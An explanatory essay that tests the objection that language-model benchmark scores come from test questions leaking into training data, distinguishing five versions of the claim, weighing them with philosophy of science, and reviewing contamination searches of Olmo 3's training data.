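# "It was in the training data": testing the standard objection to evidence of language-model ability

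## What the objection says and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish test scores as evidence of what the models can do. A common objection to a good score is that the test questions, or something close to them, were in the text the model learned from. If so, the model may have memorized the answers without being able to work them out.

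An exchange from 2023 shows how the argument usually goes. OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that OpenAI may have tested the model on its training data. Their best evidence came from programming. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for coding contests, and none of ten recent ones. The model's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor tried more problems from that year and found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy ones from before September 5 but none from after September 12. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest where the problem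 had appeared, even though it had no internet access.

For old Codeforces problems this is hard to argue with. It shows much less about the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that OpenAI apparently used a freshly written bar exam, so they need a different argument there. Any two bar exam questions, they point out, resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's daily work, so practice on old exams could inflate the estimate of a model's usefulness even if no question repeats. People use "it was in the training data" for both arguments, though evidence for one may be no evidence for the other. (An MIT researcher later raised a third problem, which Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* describes: the top-10% figure may have compared GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam at least once. That complaint stands or falls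 whatever the training data held.)

### How a language model learns, and how test questions get in

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer gives the model a vast amount of text and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example of predicting "seven" after "Four score and". After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. This process does not separate memorizing from learning general rules. Word-for-word recall works well for a passage that appears on thousands of web pages, but it is useless for one the model will encounter only once, where the model has to rely on regularities it learned elsewhere.

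Two more stages usually follow. In *fine-tuning*, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best in math and programming, where software can often do the checking. Since 2024, developers have used it to train "reasoning models", which write a long intermediate text, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer.

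The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered a model's training data. Newer material can still get in, because the later stages of training take place months after most of the text was collected.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The questions represent a much larger set that nobody has written down, and the score is useful only as an estimate of how the model would do on that larger set. The estimate can be wrong even if the questions were not in the training data, because the benchmark may sample the wrong kinds of questions. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, complains that very few people use language models to solve the kind of math problem found in the best-known benchmarks. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the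 ability that people take it to measure.

*Contamination* is a different failure, in which a model's training data contains test questions, their answers or close equivalents. It happens in ordinary ways. Researchers put benchmarks on the web for others to use, and the programs that collect training text pick up those pages and any copies they find in code repositories. Contestants discuss problems and post their solutions on forums. Users paste test questions into chatbots, and companies that train on conversations then add those questions to their training data.

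Developers also use models to generate training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how they ask a model for more problems of a certain kind, have it solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, train on those, and repeat until there are millions. Some of the generated problems may be very close to test questions, even if the developers have never seen the test. Test questions can also be copied directly into the training data at this late stage. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of the Olmo 3 model. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

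Most developers try to prevent this by *decontamination*, the removal of test questions from training data, usually by matching strings of text. For GPT-4's exams, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question, then recomputed the scores without the contaminated questions. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle because it would miss a copy of a question with the names and numbers changed.

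### Five versions of the objection

Whether a training item spoils a test question depends on how close the two are. Suppose a school textbook asks, *One tap fills a bath in 20 minutes and another fills it in 30. How long do they take together?* In one minute the first tap fills 1/20 of the bath and the second fills 1/30. Together they fill 1/12, so the answer is 12 minutes. If a model gives that answer and a critic says the problem was in the training data, the critic could mean any of five things.

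| Version | What the training data held | In the case of the bath |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | The same text | The problem word for word, perhaps with "12 minutes" underneath |
| Near-duplicate | The text reworded, translated or given new names or numbers | Two pumps that fill a pool in 3 hours and 6 hours |
| Same-method | A different-looking problem with the same solution | A cyclist rides from A to B in 20 minutes, a runner goes from B to A in 30, and they set off together. When do they meet? |
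| Same-task | Many problems of that type | Thousands of school word problems about wages, mixtures and ages, none solved by adding two rates |
| Ingredients | Only the facts and techniques that the solution combines | What a rate is, and how to add fractions |

In the first three versions, a particular training item reveals the solution. An *exact duplicate* contains the test question word for word, apart from formatting. A *semantic duplicate* may look quite different but has the same core, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. The cyclist and the runner are a semantic duplicate of the two taps because each covers a fixed fraction of the road per minute, and the fractions again add up to 1/12. *Near-duplicates* such as the two pumps are the closest kind of semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on semantic duplicates of test questions *soft contamination*.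 The same-task and ingredients versions involve no duplicates, so filtering for copies would not change anything.

The versions also differ in how much they weaken the evidence of ability. If the exact-copy version is true, the score on that question provides none. If only the ingredients version is true, the model has done what any student does who was taught fractions and rates and then meets the bath problem for the first time. To make this a criticism, the critic has to add a claim about how the model combines the ingredients. The same-method version is harder to judge. A student who noticed that the bath problem can be solved in the same way as the cyclist problem would get credit for understanding it, and it isn't obvious why a model should get none, unless the training data contained so many variants that there was little left to notice.

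The two versions also lead to different predictions. If the model had only stored the text, it should fail when the times are changed to 24 and 40 minutes, which makes the answer 15. The ingredients version is compatible with almost any result.

### Who presses the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor cover several versions of the objection in one essay. They wrote that "memorization is a spectrum." They argue that even when the exact question is missing from the training data, a corpus that large is bound to contain similar ones, so a model can answer using shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs.

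François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, makes the same-task version of the objection and has the most developed theory behind it. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how skilled it already is. Enough practice can produce almost any level of skill at a single task. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, a member of the ARC team says that the programs that beat people at chess and Go can't go and learn English. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of colored grids.

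Chollet's view has changed with the results. In 2024 he still described language models as working "via memorization and interpolation" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC benchmark, and Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to novel tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown (quoted in Willison 2024).

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, kept part of the old criticism in its April 2026 report. It says that reasoning models do adapt to new problems, but only in fields that their training covered well. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained the models on so many ARC-like puzzles that the first two benchmarks no longer require much adaptation. As evidence, it cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own number-to-color code, though the prompt mentioned neither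 ARC nor the code. The transcript is good evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that data.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced those puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and leading models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when people blamed the low scores on the bare test set-up, Chollet answered that general intelligence means facing any new task and solving it independently, not being trained for a wide range of tasks. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not artificial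 general intelligence.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes the mechanism as "approximate retrieval", meaning that the model assembles its output from similar material rather than looking up a stored answer or working one out. In a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, he reported that GPT-4 got about 30% of plans right in Blocks World, a classic exercise in stacking blocks, which was better than its predecessors. He wanted to know whether GPT-4 had begun to plan or had only become better at retrieval.

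Kambhampati still holds the hypothesis for reasoning models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places them "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. His laboratory found that replacing correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones did not worsen a model's performance on one formal reasoning task. He doesn't dispute the models' successes, including OpenAI's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. His position is hard to place among the five versions. Retrieving a similar worked problem would fit the same-method version, but "stitching together" steps for a problem nobody had solved is close to the ingredients version.

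The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave the objection its slogan in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together linguistic forms they have observed. In slides for a talk, Bender (2026) restates the argument behind it: the models are trained to predict strings of text, their only input is form, and a learner given only form learns only patterns in form. This argument is more about meaning than about tests. Applied to a test score, it becomes the broadest form of the ingredients version, because every possible answer counts as a recombination of observed text.

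### Who answers them

One reply is that the critics have quietly changed their claim. *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, held that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* uses that failed prediction to argue that skeptics retreated to claims that results can't refute. It concludes that because nobody defined the parrot thesis clearly, the thesis is refuted on some readings and still valid on others. In *polly wants a better argument*, segyges is harsher and argues that the thesis, read most charitably, is a narrow claim about one way of training, yet people use it to dismiss all language models.

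The companies make a stronger claim. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that earlier results to the contrary reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also said he would rather discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. The second remark is hard to reconcile with the first, because whether a model reasons like a human is a question about why it gets the answers right.

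Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is somewhere between the camps. She accepts that reasoning models are more accurate, but adds that the text they write does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them and that much of it can be cut without loss. She thinks how much this matters depends on the use. Scientists can benefit from AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, without knowing what associations it relies on. But when nobody can check an answer, it matters more that the model reached it for the right reason.

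### Why the dispute matters

Test scores are the main public evidence of how capable a model is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Such scores inform decisions about how tightly to guard a model. If a security score came from memorized solutions, it would overstate the danger to software the model has never seen. If the score reflects real skill but officials dismiss it as memorization, they will leave that software exposed. Careless use of the objection leads to this second mistake, which is probably worse than trusting an inflated score.

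Forecasts also depend on which version of the objection is true. The ARC Prize Foundation expected automation to spread field by field as companies pay for training data and automatic checks, starting where the investment earns a return. That follows if models can do only the kinds of tasks they were trained on. If they can combine what they learned in ways their training never covered, new abilities can appear in fields where nobody paid for them, and a government that plans job retraining or licensing rules around field-by-field automation will act too late.

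## When the objection can be tested and when it explains everything

The exact-copy version of the objection can be tested, because it predicts that a model will fail the bath problem once the times change. When the model passes, the critic can drop the claim or widen it, for instance by saying that the training data also held reworded copies. The wider claim may well be true, but each widening makes the claim fit more results, and a claim that fits every result gives no information about what the model can do.

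### What a pass is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what is lost when the objection is widened. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a model's scores are equally likely to come from a general method for some kind of problem or from recall of stored answers, so the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies those odds by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model has a general method divided by its probability if the model recalls stored answers.

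If a question has been on the web for years, both explanations predict a pass with probability 0.9. The ratio is 1, so the observer learns nothing from a pass, however hard the question was. If the question was written after the training cutoff, the general method still predicts a pass with probability 0.9, but exact-copy recall would produce one only through luck or a leak, say with probability 0.05. A pass now has a ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18. The odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95% for the general method.

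| Question and kind of recall | Chance that recall passes | Ratio for a pass | Belief in a general method after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question, any recall | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| New question, exact copies only | 0.05 | 18 | 95% | 10% |
| New question, recall that sometimes adapts | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| New question, recall widened to fit | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

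The problem is in the last row, where a critic widens "recall" until it also predicts 0.9 on new questions. This protects the objection from refutation, but "recall" now means something that solves new problems as often as a general method does, so the critic no longer denies the ability. The remaining disagreement is about how the model solves them, and pass rates on such questions can't settle that.

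The last column shows a second problem with the widened hypothesis, which is that a model's failures no longer support the critic. GPT-4's sharp drop on recent Codeforces problems supported the objection because the narrow recall hypothesis predicted it. A critic who thinks recall works just as well on new problems can't use that result and has to explain it away.

Ten passes on one new test do not multiply the odds by 18 ten times, because if the whole test had leaked, the model would pass every question on it. A second test from an unrelated author would add more evidence than ten further questions from the first.

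### When a critic may change the claim

A critic whose prediction fails can fairly ask which assumption was wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (English translation 1954) that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone. Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles, together with several other assumptions, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. His experiment showed that either the particle hypothesis or one of the other assumptions was wrong, but not which. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold any statement true if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs.

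This is a fair defense of the step from exact copies to near-duplicates. The prediction that a model will fail on the changed times also assumes that stored text is useless once the numbers change. If the training data held the bath problem with fifty different pairs of times, that assumption may be the false one. But Duhem's point doesn't imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else, as Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*. Here the adjustment is a claim about a body of text, and someone can check it by searching for the fifty versions.

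Karl Popper wanted a rule for such adjustments. As a young man, he was struck that the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler, which his friends admired, seemed to explain everything. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls of each that "whatever happened always confirmed it." His rule, from the chapter *Falsifiability* in an earlier book, is that a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory easier to test, so that the theory rules out more than before.

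When a model solves a problem that had no reworded copy in its training data, a critic may turn to the same-method version of the objection and reply that the data held a different-looking problem with the same solution. The critic can satisfy Popper's rule by defining "the same solution" in advance and predicting that the model will do worse on problems without such a match. It would then count against the critic if a search of the data found no match, or if the model did just as well without one. A critic who looks for a match only after the model passes, or simply asserts that there must be one, does not satisfy the rule, because nearly every problem resembles some other at a high enough level of abstraction. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that so large a corpus is bound to contain similar questions comes close to this, unless they specify how similar the questions must be.

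Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict because scientists keep good theories for decades despite facts that contradict them. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judged a whole series of theories by whether it led to new facts. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did so 72 years later. Lakatos called such a research programme progressive. He called Marxism degenerating, complaining that Marxists had explained their failed predictions only afterward. The excerpt *Science as Successful Prediction* gives his condition in technical form: a new theory must have more empirical content than the one it replaces, and some of the extra content must turn out to be right.

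By this standard, the step from the same-method to the same-task version has been progressive at least once. The same-method version predicts gains on questions whose duplicates the model has seen. To check whether the gains spread further, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on texts that resembled the questions without being duplicates barely changed the score. Either result could have come out the other way. A critic who waits for each new success and then says the training must have covered that kind of problem too is doing what Lakatos accused the Marxists of. Lakatos did not think it dishonest to keep trying to improve a degenerating programme, as long as the record of its failures stays public.

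The last step, to the ingredients version, fails a requirement that the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severity*. In her view, evidence supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Suppose a model solves an unfamiliar type of problem and a critic says that the necessary facts and techniques were all in the training data. That is probably true, but the critic could have said the same if the model had failed, so the result doesn't test the claim. The requirement applies equally to enthusiasts' claims. An old question is a poor test of ability, because a model that merely recalled the answer would also pass.

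### What each version predicts

The table compares the versions on five kinds of problem. "Falls" means the score drops well below the model's score on old, published questions of the same difficulty. "Reworded" includes changed numbers, and "generated" means a program filled a template with new values.

| Version | Reworded | New | Generated | Private | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Fails |
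| Near-duplicate | Holds | Falls, except on recycled questions | Holds if training covered the template | Falls, unless the questions imitate public ones | Fails |
| Same-method | Holds | Holds only where an older problem has the same solution | Holds if training held a solved case | Holds only where a public problem has the same solution | Fails, unless a known solution carries over |
| Same-task | Holds | Holds for familiar types | Holds for familiar types | Holds for familiar types | Solves only routine cases |
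| Ingredients | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

These predictions apply to a model that relies on the training items in question. A model may have memorized an answer and also be able to work it out, in which case its score does not drop even though the contamination is real. So finding copies in the training data is not enough to show that the score depended on them.

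The comparison also assumes that the old and new questions are equally difficult. If the new ones are harder, even a capable model's score will fall. This is Duhem's problem again, because the fall shows that some assumption made by the critic or the defender is wrong, but not which one. The table is most useful for ruling out versions of the objection. If a model keeps its score on new questions of an unfamiliar type, that is evidence against all of the first four versions, provided that the questions really were new and their type unfamiliar.

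### A machine that only looks things up

Logically, no amount of good behavior can rule out stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block gave the standard argument for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In one example in the paper, a man named Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people learn of the trick, they stop giving Jones credit for the chess. A tester could expose the trick by removing one of the grandmasters.

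Block's main example is harder to detect. It is a machine that stores every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the people who compiled the list of conversations did all the thinking.

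Nobody could build Block's machine. He estimates that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred, the list needs 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that this doesn't affect his argument. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even conceivable.

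Whether a lookup table could actually exist matters a great deal for test scores. Someone who says that GPT-4 recalled its answers is talking about an actual program, which has to have room for them. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot made a similar reply about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. McDermott (2013) reports in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that, in their view, an impossibly large table is no objection to a test meant for the real world. McDermott doesn't see why this should make a difference, and instead attacks Block's verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. He argues that a program could compile the table automatically from a working model of a human mind, and he sees no good reason to deny the table whatever intelligence one grants the model. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another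 reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal process.

Block also describes a smaller machine, which gets less attention but is closer to what critics of language models suspect. A machine that only had to do as well as an ordinary, distractible person might combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father". Someone could build such a machine, and a tester could expose it by asking questions its makers had not prepared for. The more questions it answers correctly beyond those it could store, the more its success must depend on the tricks. Even sums of long numbers are soon too numerous to store. If the tricks become good enough to solve most new problems, they are the ability that the critic denied.

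### People use ingredients too

The ingredients version is true of human experts as well as of the student who meets the bath problem. A mathematician who proves a theorem uses definitions, lemmas and tricks learned from others, and colleagues may argue about who had the main idea first. The critic therefore needs a further premise. It can't be that building an answer from learned parts isn't reasoning, because then no human reasons either. Bender's premise, that a learner given only form learns only patterns in form, applies regardless of the model's score or training data, so it is not an argument about contamination.

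A better premise for critics is that people learn from far less data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, develops this premise with the example of a lookup table. The table stores situations from a video game, each with the right action, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. How far the table can generalize depends entirely on how it measures similarity, and more data doesn't improve its ability to generalize. But with unlimited examples, the table will eventually play the game at any level of skill. Developers can therefore increase skill by adding data, so skill alone doesn't show whether they have a good learner or a large table.

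Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2 and was trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet thinks skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, who isn't born knowing the game and has only part of one lifetime to learn it, but poor evidence in a machine, which can train on far more play.

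His measure of efficiency therefore takes into account what a system started with, what it has experienced and how far the new tasks are from both. *Local generalization* means handling new cases of a familiar task. *Broad generalization* covers a whole field, including situations the developers did not foresee, and *extreme generalization* covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The tasks should be new to the developers as well, since a developer who knows the test can build the solution in. Taking distance into account makes the ingredients version testable again, because it now predicts that scores will fall as problems get further from what the training covered, which may be true of only some models.

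In 2019 Chollet thought that all deep-learning systems, including language models, were local generalizers. He accepted that this might change, and after o3 he said that it had begun to.

Even if his premise is right, a system can learn something inefficiently and still be able to do it. A person who took ten years to learn French speaks French. If officials want to know whether a model can break into a computer network, the amount of text it trained on is irrelevant. That amount matters more for predicting how the model will do in fields where little data exists. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, takes a similar middle position, arguing that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but that the ordinary notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to it.

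It is also unclear what to count as experience. A model looks as if it needs far more experience than a human if we count everything it read in pretraining, but it could look like a fast learner if we count only what it sees after an unfamiliar task begins. Critics tend to use the first count, while a test such as ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the second. Neither count is wrong, but a critic who switches between them after seeing the results is widening the claim again.

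### Is it all interpolation?

Some critics put the point about distance in geometric terms. Chollet's word "interpolation" means filling in gaps between examples a system has seen, as opposed to extrapolation, which means going beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that on the usual definition this contrast is useless for modern systems.

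The definition uses the *convex hull*. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside. Computers represent an image or a text as many numbers, so each example is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A new point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the old ones in even one direction, and more dimensions mean more directions in which this can happen. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point will almost certainly land outside unless the number of examples exceeds about 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*. In 100 dimensions, that is roughly 11 trillion examples.

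Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers a trained network uses to describe each ImageNet picture and kept only some of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but with 30, only 1% did. Since such networks classify new pictures very well, either they extrapolate all the time or the hull is the wrong test of extrapolation.

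Later work favors the second conclusion. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) reports that in the smaller spaces some networks form internally, most test examples lie inside the hull. But whether an example was inside the hull was a poor guide to whether the network would make a mistake on it. Distance from the training examples was a better guide, as accuracy fell with distance even inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull, but not very far from it, at a distance of about 27% of its diameter.

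So experiments can check the claim that a model "fails far from its training data", but "it only interpolates" explains nothing until the critic says what the distances are. These experiments used image classifiers and other fairly simple networks, so their distances don't carry over directly to language models. A worded problem may be close to a training text in topic but far from it in method. The texts that did so little to raise Olmo 3's MuSR score were the nearest ones by a standard measure of similarity, which suggests that the distance that matters is in the solution, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

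### Explaining away every failure

People who believe that models reason can protect that belief just as well. If a model fails, they can say that the prompt was bad, the question was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong or the model was out of date. Popper's *Falsifiability* lists similar ways to save a theory, including blaming the measuring instruments, doubting the experimenter and pleading that we have not yet mastered the theory.

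Some of these excuses are correct. Block distinguishes a capacity from a disposition to use it. A paralyzed person can have the capacity to act intelligently without showing it. Similarly, a model might be able to solve a problem but fail because of the prompt's wording. But if "a bad prompt" means any prompt on which the model fails, the claim that it succeeds with good prompts is true by definition. To test that claim, a defender has to choose the prompt first and then use it on fresh questions. Otherwise, a success could be luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer and someone tries fifty prompts with independent guesses, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

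Some people blamed ARC-AGI-3's bare test set-up for the low early scores. If they were right, the same model should do much better in another set-up, which can be tested. GPT-6 Astra later did, though this doesn't show that the earlier models would have done well in a better set-up. Bubeck attributed older failures to a training quirk in obsolete models, and researchers can test that explanation by repeating the old experiments on current models.

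Popper's standard for refutation is also useful on this side. He required an effect that others can reproduce, not just a few stray observations. One embarrassing answer that spreads on social media is a stray observation. If a model solves a set of problems and then reliably fails when someone changes only the names, a defender who blames the prompt has to explain why the same prompt worked before the change.

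## Looking for the test questions in the training data

Anyone who can read a model's training data can check the first three versions of the objection directly, by searching the data for the test questions or their duplicates. Searches of open data have found many duplicates that developers' filters miss. But few companies let outsiders search their data, so for most well-known models, researchers can only feed in text and look in the output for signs that the questions were in the training data. These indirect tests have turned out to be much less reliable than they first seemed.

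### Matching strings of words

The simplest search looks for shared runs of words. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, and described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A program flags a test question if any run of 13 consecutive words in it also occurs anywhere in the training data.

The bath problem has 20 words, so it contains eight such runs. Suppose a web page has the same problem with the times changed to 24 and 40 minutes. None of the eight runs will match, because each contains at least one of the numbers that changed. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same weakness in GPT-4's filter.

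The 13-word rule also flags harmless text. Three of GPT-3's benchmarks consist of questions about a given passage, and the rule flagged over 90% of those questions. In every case that OpenAI inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers. In a test of reversing words, the matches were mostly palindromes such as "kayak".

OpenAI had meant to delete all the overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI instead compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on only the unflagged questions. If the model had relied on stored answers, it should have scored lower on the unflagged questions. On most benchmarks the two scores were nearly the same, even though the rule had flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks.

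One exception was PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the score fell by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorize, showed a similar fall, so OpenAI suspected that the flagged questions were easier. The same kind of bias could hide memorization if the unflagged questions were easier, but OpenAI thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero.

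### Searching by meaning

A search for the cyclist and the runner can't rely on shared words, but it can compare *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The search embeds every test question and every training text, then keeps the closest pairs. A person or another language model then has to judge whether each pair is a duplicate, because two problems about baths may need quite different mathematics.

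Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search Olmo 3's publicly available training data for duplicates of two programming benchmarks. These were MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of 468 problems from the programming contest website of that name. They embedded about 260 GB of text, which included a random 1% of the pretraining data and everything from the later stages. For each problem, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each match was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the matches Flash had flagged.

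Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. Pairs like this, with different problem statements but the same algorithm, made up 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. Only 15% of the CodeForces pairs were close to word-for-word. The evidence therefore mostly supports the same-method version of the objection.

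The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds, because we should expect a rate of 100% for such standard exercises. One problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a few lines of code containing the formula, which any large collection of code will include. The CodeForces figure is more informative, since contest organizers try to write problems that people haven't seen before.

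To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any group of non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge missed many real duplicates, and because they did not search 99% of the pretraining data or check more distant matches.

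That is probably right, but the wrongly accepted pairs matter more than a rate of 5.5% suggests, because a problem counts as contaminated if the judge accepts even one of its hundred matches. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If those errors were independent and the second judge did not recheck them, about 99% of problems with no duplicate would appear to have one.

Counting only the closest match also reduces false alarms, since each problem then has only one chance to produce one. By that count, about 90% of MBPP problems still had a duplicate, so the MBPP result holds. The CodeForces figure drops from 75.9% to 28.4%. The higher figure may well be correct, because the judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labeled sample, but there were only 23 such pairs.

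The search found no duplicates of MuSR, whose questions are long murder mysteries. This is good evidence that the questions were absent from the later training stages, which the search covered in full, but weak evidence that they were absent from the pretraining data, of which it covered only a 1% sample. A sample of that size has a 99% chance of missing a text that occurs once, and about a 37% chance of missing all of a hundred scattered copies.

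Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the confirmed pairs through the filters developers have described in their publications. The table shows the share of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-word runs) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
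| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

On raw data, the same filters would remove a larger share than these numbers show, because Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned this data and probably removed the copies that are easiest to catch. But test scores depend on what is left after filtering, and that was nearly everything these searchers found. In nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every named decontamination method compares strings. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter for meaning without describing it. So a developer's report that it decontaminated the training data is some evidence against the exact-copy version of the objection and almost none against the same-method version.

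### From a match to a cause

Even an exact copy of a test question in the training data may add little to a score. Half of ZebraLogic, including at least 70% of its larger puzzles, leaked into Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The model scored 18% on the benchmark after fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for the second stage, so they credit that gain to better general reasoning. They think the copies probably explain the last 4.5 points. The final score is well below the share of puzzles that leaked, so training on a puzzle was not enough for the model to solve it.

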